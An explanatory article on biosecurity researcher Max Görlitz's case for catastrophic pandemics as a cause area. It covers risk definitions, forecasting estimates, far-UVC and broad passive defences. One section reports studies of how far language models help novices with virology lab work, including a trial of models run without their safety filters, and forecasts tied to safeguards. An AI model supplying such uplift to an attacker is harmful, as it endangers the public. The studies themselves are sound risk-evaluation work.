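# Max Görlitz on global catastrophic biological risks as a cause area

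## Who Max Görlitz is and what the written case consists of

Max Görlitz is a biosecurity researcher with a background in medicine and genomics who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum. Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and containing dangerous biological agents, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. They call the broad problems competing for those resources cause areas. One of these is global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), roughly the risk that a biological agent causes sudden worldwide harm and nobody can control it.

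Görlitz treats catastrophic pandemics as a leading priority, but argues mostly about which defences to build. Görlitz's estimates of the size of the risk and how it ranks against other problems are rough and heavily hedged. Görlitz wrote that "these numbers are made up" next to the main estimate, in *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* (2024). No single essay sets out the whole case, which is spread across short posts, comments and a paper.

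### From medicine to pandemic defences

Görlitz studied clinical medicine in Munich for three years and organised the city's EA group for more than two. By January 2023 Görlitz was a research affiliate at SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic pandemics, and was studying the safety of far-UVC. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of about 200 to 235 nanometres, which researchers hope can inactivate airborne pathogens in occupied rooms. Görlitz's work at SecureBio and the MIT Media Lab led to a review paper on the safety of high doses.

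Görlitz then did a master's in genomic medicine at Oxford, with a thesis on a sequencing method that extracts a pathogen's genetic material from a sample. After that, Görlitz joined the European Commission's Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA). A forum profile that Görlitz updated in July 2026 describes the job as centred on research funding for diagnostics, protective equipment, medical devices and sequencing. Görlitz is now a fellow at Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, and is looking into whether drug-free nasal sprays could help prevent respiratory infections. *Jacob Swett*, a page from the research training programme MATS on projects that Blueprint's founder supervises, lists nasal sprays alongside far-UVC, air filtration and protective equipment.

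Görlitz spent a formative research job on far-UVC and later recommended that more people work on technologies like it. Görlitz raised this first, admitting in the 2024 post to being "probably biased" and to possible motivated reasoning. The recommendation may still be right, but the possible bias is a reason to rely more on trials of the technology than on Görlitz's enthusiasm for it. The HERA job came after the last of the forum posts, so the posts can't show whether working at a public funder changed Görlitz's view.

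### The texts and how much weight they bear

Görlitz's forum page lists posts from 2020 to March 2024, many of them on unrelated subjects such as meditation on caring or the Giving Pledge. The ones that matter here, with the paper added, are these:

- *4 July 2022.* *All moral decisions in life are on a heavy-tailed distribution* is a two-minute post for newcomers to EA, which Görlitz offered as "strong opinions, weakly held"; it contains the one explicit ranking of pandemics against other causes.
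- *31 July 2023.* *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* is a full-length post about a single technology, and readers gave it more votes than anything else Görlitz has posted.
- *17 September 2023.* *Map of the biosecurity landscape* is a directory with many contributors, useful as a picture of the field but not an argument for entering it.
- *11 March 2024.* *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* is a two-minute draft, and the nearest thing to a general statement of the case.
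- *11 March 2024.* *Why are we not using upper-room ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) more?*, which went up three minutes later, is a longer post on an older system that disinfects air above head height.
- *May 2024.* *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies*, which Happenstance's *Maximilian Görlitz* lists under that month, is a peer-reviewed review article on what the light does to skin and eyes.

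Outside experts checked the review article before a journal published it, whereas nobody checks forum posts in advance, though readers vote on them and debate them in the comments. The March 2024 draft appeared during Draft Amnesty Week, when the forum encourages people to publish unfinished work, and its header carries a warning that it may not be "fully thought through, or fully fact-checked". Görlitz seems to have left part of the template in by accident, since the guidelines for commenters still begin with an instruction to "keep one and delete the rest". The option below that instruction invites comments that develop the ideas and discourages criticism for now.

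Görlitz's comments are looser still. Each answers one reader on one point, and Görlitz sometimes acknowledges the limits of an answer. In a 2023 reply about immunity, for example, Görlitz wrote, "I'm not terribly knowledgeable here". But the comments also fill gaps in the posts. When a reader of the 2024 draft suggested that uncertainty about future threats was itself a reason to prefer broad defences, Görlitz agreed and called it an implicit premise of the post.

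The draft comes closest to a general case, but it is among the least finished of the texts, and it would be unfair to treat it as Görlitz's settled position. The only peer-reviewed text deals with a narrow question about safety.

The July 2026 profile also includes Görlitz's view that people should be "more ambitious about eradicating many infectious diseases". He says he believes this strongly but names no diseases, gives no argument and does not connect it with catastrophic pandemics. Work on either problem needs better tools against infection, but eradication is about diseases that already circulate, while the 2024 draft is about a pathogen that may not exist yet.

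### What counts as a global catastrophic biological risk

Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the first working definition of a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) in 2017. ContagionLive (2017) quoted it in full in *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk By Any Other Name Would Smell As Sweet*. A GCBR is an event in which biological agents "could lead to sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector could not control even by acting together. The agent may emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory or be released deliberately. Unchecked, such an event would cause great suffering and loss of life, and would do lasting damage to things like governments, economies and global security.

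The definition deliberately sets no minimum number of deaths, because the harm might take another form, such as infertility. It also distinguishes GCBRs from pandemics, which are epidemics that have spread across much of the world. A GCBR need not be a pandemic. The 2009 H1N1 influenza was a pandemic but was too mild to qualify as a GCBR, while HIV/AIDS might qualify, depending on who is judging.

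In the same year, four Stanford researchers criticised the Johns Hopkins group's definition in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Palmer, Tiu and colleagues, 2017). They objected to the word "sudden" because several smaller outbreaks, or slow damage to a population's health, could add up to a catastrophe without any single dramatic event. They also noted that the group did not say decisively which past or future events would qualify. Their example of H1N1 shows why that is hard. Health systems failed to contain it, partly because vaccine delivery was poor, so it met the definition's criterion about control but not the one about extraordinary harm. Whether a pathogen becomes a GCBR therefore depends on defences as well as on the pathogen.

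Other writers define a global catastrophe by the number of deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely set the threshold at 100 million in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). COVID-19 falls well short of that, with around seven million recorded deaths, though many estimates are higher. Under the Johns Hopkins wording, a reader could argue either way. Görlitz's 2024 estimate also concerns pandemics that kill more than 100 million people, but Görlitz cites no source for choosing that threshold.

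An existential risk is more severe than a global catastrophic risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a review, repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the term only for total extinction. Under either definition, the deaths of 100 million people, a little over 1% of everyone alive, would be a historic disaster but not by themselves an existential one.

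*Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023), written for the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, defines GCBRs as events that could severely damage civilisation and perhaps endanger its long-term survival. A reader who applies that definition to Görlitz's draft will think it claims more than it does, because Görlitz gives a figure for mass death but none for extinction.

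The draft opens with another EA term, "scope-sensitive biosecurity", which Görlitz doesn't define. It usually means biosecurity work that weights threats by how many people they could harm, and so focuses most on the worst cases. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that kills 500 million people amounts to 500,000 deaths on average, fifty times the toll of an outbreak that is certain to kill 10,000. A scope-sensitive planner would prioritize the unlikely pandemic, while a health ministry responsible for this year's outbreaks might well not. The phrase has no authoritative source. When Alix Pham, who also contributed to Görlitz's map, defined it in *Scope-Sensitive Biosecurity Policy in France* (2024), Pham used a barely changed definition from the chatbot Claude Haiku.

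### How effective altruists compare causes

Weighting by scale is only part of how EA decides between causes. The usual test has three parts. Importance (or scale) is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort goes into it already. People who want to put numbers on them often write the test as a product:

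good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The intermediate units cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. Neglected causes do well because of the last factor. A million dollars increases a field's funding by 10% if it has ten million dollars, but by only 0.01% if it has ten billion. Because the factors multiply, an error in any of them makes the answer wrong by the same factor.

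The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has applied this test to GCBRs and, according to the EA Forum's entry on *Global catastrophic biological risk*, placed them in its top tier. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* calls progress "moderately tractable", with many ways to lower the risk a little but no easy "silver bullets".

Neglectedness is the most contestable of the three. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts US biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019, and cites an estimate of around $130 billion for worldwide spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks. The field as a whole is therefore not neglected, but 80,000 Hours argues that few people in biosecurity work specifically on the worst cases, and that such projects get a small share of the money. This argument is weaker if hospital capacity, disease surveillance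 and vaccine factories would also help in an extreme pandemic, because much of the $130 billion would then already count towards the problem. If an extreme pandemic would overwhelm them, little of the current spending addresses the worst cases, and an extra dollar would achieve more.

Görlitz doesn't go through the three tests in either the 2022 post or the 2024 draft. The post compares causes by importance alone, and the draft is about how to divide resources within biosecurity rather than how much biosecurity should get.

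### The map of biosecurity organisations

Görlitz has also tried to show who works on the problem. Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues made the 2023 map because newcomers kept asking about the field and there was no single introduction to send them. They wanted something like aisafety.world, an existing map of AI safety groups, and called their version an attempt at a "minimum viable product". The map sorts entries into policy bodies, technical research, training programmes and funders. Most entries have a line or two of description, often in the organisation's own words.

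*Map of the biosecurity landscape*, by Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues, is an open Google document that Görlitz started. Other people in the field added entries, and anyone could comment. By its last significant update, in December 2023, it named twelve contributors and had widened from groups working explicitly on GCBRs to biosecurity in general. The later version includes long-established think tanks such as the Council on Foreign Relations, and a charity on drug-resistant microbes that the compilers mark as "not GCBR-focused". The wider scope makes the map more useful to someone looking for a job, but less reliable as a measure of how many people work on GCBRs.

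In September 2025 Görlitz added a note that the map was largely out of date and directed readers to biosecurity.world, which a volunteer team had launched a year earlier. In *Announcing: biosecurity.world*, Pham, Andréoletti and colleagues (2024) reported that the site had about 120 organisations, written inclusion criteria and a filter for organisations with a GCBR focus. They also acknowledged a heavy bias towards the United States and a lesser one towards the UK and Europe. The site's team now says that researchers review each submission individually and that it records its inclusion decisions so that others can challenge them, a more formal process than Görlitz's map had.

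Lists like these are good evidence that a field exists and has certain kinds of institution, and they can hint at proportions. The 2023 map lists more than $200 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder on it with an explicit focus on catastrophic biological risk, and more than $1.6 billion in pledges to the World Bank's Pandemic Fund, which supports preparedness in poorer countries. This fits the claim that work on the worst cases is the smaller part, but it compares only two entries.

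Counting entries would be more misleading, because a government department and a student group each take up one line. The compilers wrote that most of the relevant technical work happens in universities and, to a lesser extent, in companies, but the December 2023 version names only one academic lab. Entries also go out of date quickly. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which is on the map, closed in April 2024. The June 2026 issue of *GCBR Organization Updates*, a newsletter by Tessa and Anemone that the map recommends, leads with Active Site, which studies advanced AI in synthetic biology and isn't on the map. No directory of this kind records whether an organisation has made a pandemic less likely or less deadly.

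## How likely and how large a catastrophic pandemic is: history, forecasts and expert estimates

The first premise of Görlitz's 2024 draft is that the risk of catastrophic pandemics in the coming decades "seems significant". Görlitz suggests a chance above 1% that a pandemic kills more than 100 million people by 2050, but notes that the numbers are made up. If the risk is the same every year, 1% between the date of the post and the end of 2050 is about 0.04% a year, or one such pandemic every 2,700 years. This is a low threshold, but Görlitz only needs the risk to be big enough to plan for.

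The estimate combines natural pandemics, which start without anyone modifying or releasing a pathogen, and engineered ones, caused by a pathogen that people modified or built. Görlitz comes closer to separating them in the next premise, that better prevention and early detection only delay an outbreak and "at some point, a horrible pandemic will start". Görlitz thinks this premise matters most to people who mainly fear bioterrorism, since competent terrorists could plausibly get around preventive measures.

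These two premises are hard to reconcile. At a constant 1% every 27 years, it would take more than 1,800 years for a pandemic of this size to become more likely than not. Someone who is sure that a horrible pandemic will come must think the risk is well above 1% or rising, or have a smaller pandemic or a very long timescale in mind, and Görlitz doesn't say which.

Görlitz also doesn't say how likely a pandemic is to end humanity. None of the post titles on Görlitz's forum page is about extinction from pandemics, and extinction doesn't come up in Görlitz's replies under the 2024 draft or in the recent comments on Görlitz's profile. The 2023 map by Görlitz and colleagues has a heading for think tanks that focus on "catastrophic or existential risks from pandemics", but gives no probability for either.

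### The historical record

Few pandemics have killed as many people as Görlitz has in mind. The Black Death killed between 75 and 200 million people in the fourteenth century. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 is usually estimated to have killed around 50 million, though the Mindplex magazine article *The Big One* gives a figure of "perhaps 100 million", which is at the top of the range. The world's population has since grown from under two billion to over eight billion, so 50 million deaths then would be equivalent to over 200 million today.

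The largest forecasting exercise on the subject also measured deaths as a share of the population. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran a five-month tournament on existential risk. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the biological results. Two questions concerned a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. That is about 80 million people today, close to Görlitz's threshold.

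The forecasting teams disagreed about how often this had happened. Most put the historical rate between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, and the most common figure was 0.3% to 0.35%, or about one event every three centuries. Several noted that this would imply a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The same rate gives 8% or 9% over Görlitz's shorter period, and even 0.1% a year gives between 2% and 3%, so "more than 1%" is an understatement if the past is any guide.

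Most forecasters thought the historical record overstates today's risk, because we now have antibiotics, vaccines and disease surveillance. One team also noted that many of the worst epidemics began when an old disease reached people with no immunity to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. In a connected world, deaths on that scale would require a new pathogen. But travel now spreads disease faster, populations are older, and changes in land use may expose people to new pathogens. COVID-19 gives some support to both views, since it reached most of the world within months but vaccines arrived within a year.

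Deliberate attacks have killed far fewer people. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, killed five people. Williams counts one twentieth-century case of a state killing more than 1,000 people with biological weapons, Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who was running Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the Soviet Union later had tens of thousands of scientists working on such weapons in breach of an international treaty. He said that the accidents in the Soviet programme had stayed fairly contained.

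Nothing in this record comes near 100 million deaths. Anyone who extrapolated from it would assign nearly all of Görlitz's 1% to natural pandemics, so the case for worrying about engineered pandemics depends on the future being different from the past.

### What forecasters expect

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, and 80 were experts, including 14 on biological risk. The table gives the median forecasts that Williams reports from the superforecasters and the biorisk experts. The forecasts run to 2100, though Williams implies the year without stating it for the first two rows. "Natural" here means only that the pathogen was not genetically engineered.

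| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity in five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% in five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% in five years | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% in five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
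| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |

The first two rows are the best available check on Görlitz's premise. If the risk is the same every year, the superforecasters' estimates imply a 2–3% chance by 2050 and the experts' imply about 6%, counting both natural and engineered pathogens. These figures are rough, because medians can't strictly be added and the risk from engineered pathogens may come later in the century, but both are above 1%.

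The two groups disagree far more about the worst outcomes. The superforecasters' medians imply that about one in 80 engineered pandemics that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone, while the experts' medians imply one in three. So most of the gap between their extinction estimates comes from disagreement about whether such a pandemic would kill nearly everyone, and the rest from disagreement about how likely one is.

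There are good reasons not to rely on the experts' estimates of extinction risk. Only seven of the original 14 biorisk experts answered the final survey, and eight of the 14 were graduate students. In reply to a reader, Williams and the tournament team said the experts were probably more worried than most people in the field, because the team had recruited partly through the EA Forum and organisations that work on existential risk. The superforecasters have a better forecasting record, but mostly on short-term questions.

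The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was that there would be no biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, either by states or by others. The superforecasters, who were less worried overall, expected slightly more such attacks (0.15 by states and 0.038 by others). The later end date of the overall forecasts may explain some of the discrepancy. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to specific routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

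For a later survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, but at 1.5% if a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots, could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect an LLM to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, Görlitz's former employer, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

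An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is a thousandth the size of Görlitz's pandemic, which kills 100 million. If the chance of a human-caused epidemic reaching 100,000 deaths is 0.3% a year, about one in eight of these epidemics would have to grow past 100 million deaths for them alone to produce a 1% chance of a pandemic that large by 2050. At 1.5% a year, one in forty would be enough. The institute's summary doesn't estimate that fraction, so the survey doesn't show how much engineered pathogens add to Görlitz's figure. It does suggest that the amount depends on safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make a living virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

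### Engineered pathogens and extinction

The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. Hadshar, who compared these figures with the tournament's in work for the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that they aren't directly comparable. Ord's period runs to 2120, and Ord, like Bostrom, counts more than extinction as an existential catastrophe. Asked about "our lifetimes" in the 2025 interview, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a catastrophe that would threaten human survival at "something like 1% to 3%". 80,000 Hours puts the risk of extinction over the next hundred years at "potentially as high as 1 in 100".

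The estimates for natural pandemics are fairly close. Ord's is 0.01%, the same as the tournament experts' median, and the superforecasters' is about five times lower. For engineered pandemics, Ord's estimate is more than 300 times the superforecasters'.

Snyder-Beattie argues that an engineered pathogen would be much worse than a natural one, partly because people who build a weapon can aim for harm directly. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and Snyder-Beattie expects one that is still evolving to become less lethal (though there are many exceptions). Snyder-Beattie adds that a very deadly disease can keep spreading if serious illness comes long after infection, as it does with HIV, so the common reassurance that such diseases burn out by killing their hosts too fast doesn't always hold.

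The argument also depends on how many people could cause a pandemic. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and co-founder of SecureBio, predicted in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled individuals would have access to the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. If he is right, the record of attacks from a time when very few people had this ability is of little use for predicting future ones. With so many people able to cause a pandemic, the risk would be serious even if very few of them wanted to.

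Many of the tournament's forecasters were unconvinced. Some doubted that anyone could easily make a pathogen that was both lethal and contagious enough, and others doubted that anyone who had one would use it. A contagious weapon can't be aimed and may spread back to the country that released it. Snyder-Beattie accepts that this is a strong argument but points out that the Soviet Union spent heavily on contagious weapons anyway, partly because of bureaucratic interests that had developed within the programme. This is good evidence that states will build irrational weapons, but weaker evidence that they will use them, since the Soviet Union never started a pandemic.

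The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written a long series of posts criticising estimates of existential risk, objects to how effective altruists argue for these numbers. In the December 2023 instalment of *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad says the earlier posts gave a dozen preliminary reasons to doubt that biological risks are as high as leading effective altruists think. In the later ones, Thorstad examines whether effective altruists' own arguments are strong enough to overcome that doubt. Thorstad finds that many of the estimates in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 paper are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, and that the paper has little credible support even for the lower numbers. Thorstad also argues that Ord doesn't give enough support for either the 1 in 10,000 or the 1 in 30 estimate.

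Much of this disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Thorstad starts out sceptical and wants a reason to change his mind. Someone on Ord's side can answer that a new technology never has a track record, so the lack of precedent proves little. Ord also warned readers that his figures were meant to show the right order of magnitude and were not precise. That caveat doesn't help much against Thorstad, because he disputes the order of magnitude.

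The tournament experts' 1% for extinction is closer to Ord's estimate, but it comes from seven people who gave no reasons, so it is open to the same complaint. They had no chance to give reasons because the organisers kept the extinction questions out of the main tournament, where written arguments might have given readers dangerous ideas. That risk is a fair reply to Thorstad, since some of the support for a high estimate may be unsafe to publish. But withholding the support also leaves outsiders unable to check the estimate, and they have little reason to accept Ord's 1 in 30 on trust.

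Görlitz's premise holds despite the objection because it concerns 100 million deaths, and natural pandemics alone might be enough to justify it. The EA Forum's entry on *Global catastrophic biological risk* also distinguishes catastrophic from existential risk, saying that pathogens probably pose only the former, though work in the life sciences might one day pose the latter. Thorstad's criticism matters more to readers who care about pandemics mainly because they might end humanity, and Görlitz's posts don't give those readers the argument they need.

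### AI and access to laboratory skills

Esvelt's prediction is about access to information, but people also need practical skill to use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI supplies that skill. Their nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading LLMs of summer 2025, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks related to virology, with safety training but no technical instruction.

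The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. On one task, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The LLM group also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

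The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from those models, but poor evidence that they had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which suggests that one thing they lacked was a chance to see how the work is done.

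The trial's conditions also differed from the real world, some making success easier and others making it harder. Participants had a working laboratory and supplies, which a lone attacker would have to find. But they had only eight weeks, and many had little practice at getting good answers out of an LLM. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, particularly for newer models and for tools built on top of them. AI companies have since replaced every model in the trial with much stronger ones. The trial shows that in mid-2025 a model could do very well on written biology tests without making novices much better in the laboratory, but it can't show whether that is still true.

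In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before they learned this result, and 65 of them again afterwards. Beforehand, the median respondent expected 27% of the LLM group to finish the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. Among the 65 who answered again, the median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though 30 of them didn't change their estimate.

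The starting figure of 0.3% is lower than the earlier survey would suggest. The median expert in that survey said the risk would rise to 1.5% once an LLM matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test. By the time of this survey, o3 had done so, yet the median was still 0.3%, even for a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different respondents, so this doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But it suggests that people's predictions of what they would believe after an advance in AI are a poor guide to what forecasters believe once it has happened. The middle half of the first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range that the median alone doesn't show.

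Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecaster expected 7% of the LLM group to finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. These forecasts could be wrong in either direction. Forecasters had expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on paper, and to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did.

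## Whether defences can work: the argument for broad protection and the trials behind it

Money and careers should go to a large risk only if they can reduce it. Most of Görlitz's March 2024 draft, *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, is about what would reduce this one. Görlitz's answer is broad defences, which protect against many pathogens without anyone knowing which one is spreading. The draft's examples are high-grade protective equipment ("super-PPE"), air filtration and far-UVC.

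### From delay to passive protection

After the premise about the size of the risk, the argument has three steps. The first is that prevention and early detection only delay an outbreak. This understates the value of both, because a measure that halved the yearly risk would roughly halve the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, and a delay gives people time to build other defences.

Görlitz expects medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and antivirals, to arrive far too late in the worst cases, because developers probably have to tailor them to the pathogen. Görlitz gives no figures, but for illustration, if infections double every three days, one infection could in theory grow to more than the world's population within 100 days. If something slows the spread so that infections double every six days, there would be about 100,000 after the same time. A vaccine that took 100 days would be useless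 in the first case but very valuable in the second.

Görlitz concludes that the most crucial defences will be broad ones, and especially likes those that are also passive, which keep working once installed without anyone having to notice an outbreak or change their behaviour. Protective equipment is broad but not passive, since people have to put it on and wear it properly. Filters and far-UVC are both, and Görlitz adds triethylene glycol vapour and microwaves "if they work". Görlitz writes that enough far-UVC could in theory stop an outbreak without anyone ever learning of it.

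An outbreak dies out only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, which is a demanding standard for defences to meet. If each case would otherwise infect three people, the defences have to prevent more than two-thirds of transmission. For something as contagious as measles, they have to prevent more than 90%. In the 2023 post on far-UVC, Görlitz hoped that lamps running at emergency doses might achieve this even for measles, but said that nobody knew what dose it would take. Lamps in public buildings can't stop people infecting their families at home, and cleaning the air doesn't prevent diseases spread by sex or insect bites.

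### The objections in the draft and the comments

Görlitz lists several counterarguments, and the first two are about vaccines. The first is that no law of physics prevents people from developing and deploying a vaccine within a day, and enough engineering effort could in principle produce doses faster than a pathogen spreads. The second is that researchers might develop vaccines and antivirals that work against a whole family of viruses. The draft doesn't answer either point directly, though both challenge the claim that medicine will be too late. A family-wide vaccine given in advance would itself be a broad defence. One possible reply is that an attacker could choose a virus from a family that no vaccine covers.

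The next objection draws on the "Swiss cheese model", in which every layer of protection has holes and safety comes from stacking many layers. Görlitz agrees with it and says the draft is only about relative importance. His position is much more modest than the title suggests. A "czar of biosecurity resources" who shared his views would redistribute those resources "only marginally differently", with slightly more for broad defences.

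A reader found the proposed shift in resources surprisingly modest, given how much more money seems to go to vaccines and other medical countermeasures than to passive defences, and asked whose resources Görlitz meant. The draft doesn't specify whose money would move or what percentage. Moving 1% of the world's roughly $130 billion in outbreak spending would provide $1.3 billion a year for broad defences, while moving 1% of what EA funders spend would change very little.

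Görlitz also considers the view that prevention is best because stopping an outbreak is much better than defending against one, but responds that prevention is very hard. Diplomacy to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, is slow, and Görlitz thinks technical solutions look much easier. One technical solution, having DNA suppliers screen orders, is itself preventive, and Görlitz calls it a good approach. Passive defences can also work like prevention if they block the first transmission from patient zero, and they might deter attackers who expect to fail. Görlitz hopes early-warning systems would deter attackers too.

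A commenter from Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, liked the deterrence argument but said it needed another premise about what the attackers would do instead. The commenter thought most would switch to something less dangerous, such as chemical weapons, which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used after its biological attacks failed. Görlitz conceded that this was a new point and that the answer seemed to depend on context and would be hard to determine with any confidence. Another reply in the thread offered a reason to worry less: deterrence works best on attackers with few resources, and a weapon that copies itself is probably the most dangerous thing they could use.

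The same commenter used the phrase "pandemic Maginot lines" in an argument from uncertainty, which Görlitz accepted. France built the Maginot Line against a German invasion, and in 1940 the German army went around it. A stockpile of vaccines against last century's weapons could fail in the same way. This may be the best argument for broad defences in the exchange, and it doesn't depend on vaccines being slow.

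Görlitz's last counterargument is the possible bias from having worked on far-UVC, and the draft has no rebuttal to it.

### How well far-UVC cleans the air

Görlitz's evidence that far-UVC cleans air comes from *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, by Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022). They released the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* continuously into a sealed chamber about the size of a small bedroom, where ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. Once the level of bacteria had stabilised, they switched on five ceiling lamps. The level fell by 98.4% in less than five minutes with peak doses just under the US limit for skin, and by 92% in under 15 minutes with doses close to the much stricter international limit.

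Engineers convert results like these into equivalent air changes per hour, the amount of ventilation that would clean the air equally well. In a well-mixed room with a steady source, the level of bacteria is inversely proportional to the total rate of removal:

share of bacteria left = ventilation ÷ (ventilation + effect of the lamps)

At the US limit, 1.6% of the bacteria remained, so the total was 3 ÷ 0.016, or about 187 air changes an hour. The lamps supplied about 184 of those. At the international limit they supplied about 35, still more than the 6 to 15 that Eadie and colleagues calculate for a portable air cleaner in the same chamber.

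In a comment on a Founders Pledge report, Görlitz was sceptical of estimates in the hundreds. Many came from tests on coronaviruses, which Görlitz recalled are unusually easy to inactivate, and most of the highest seemed to come from computer models. Neither objection applies to this study, which physically measured the effect on a bacterium that is harder to inactivate than influenza or coronaviruses. But Görlitz also expected real rooms to be messier, and that concern does apply because the air in the chamber was well mixed. Eadie and colleagues warn that the reduction could be significantly lower in larger rooms where the air mixes less well.

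Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, moved the test to a room where people were cleaning mouse cages. The light markedly reduced the infectious virus in the air, but they did not measure how many people fell ill.

### Whether people catch fewer infections

Görlitz wrote in 2023 that "we don't know how well this translates" into fewer infections. The older evidence is about upper-room ultraviolet, which uses 254-nanometre light above head height. William Wells and colleagues tested it in Pennsylvania schools during a measles epidemic in 1941 and published the results the next year. Görlitz calculated from their data that 24% of susceptible children caught measles in classrooms with the lamps, compared with 59% in classrooms without them.

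Later school trials were disappointing. In 1954 Britain's Medical Research Council reported "no appreciable effect on the total sickness absence" in urban primary schools. Görlitz's post on upper-room ultraviolet repeats a common explanation, that the children also mixed in places without lamps. Two children who sat together under the lamps might still infect each other on the school bus. (Görlitz drafted that post in 2022 and warned on publishing it that some of its views were probably out of date.)

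The explanation is plausible, but people could use it to excuse almost any failed trial. Total sickness absence was also a crude outcome measure, since it includes illnesses that don't spread through the air. If the bus explanation is right, it accounts for the trial's result but also creates a problem for Görlitz's argument, because lamps may then achieve little until they cover most of the places where people meet. Experiments on guinea pigs are a clearer test because the animals aren't exposed to infection elsewhere. In one that Eadie and colleagues cite, 35% of guinea pigs caught tuberculosis from patients without upper-room ultraviolet, compared with 9.5% with it.

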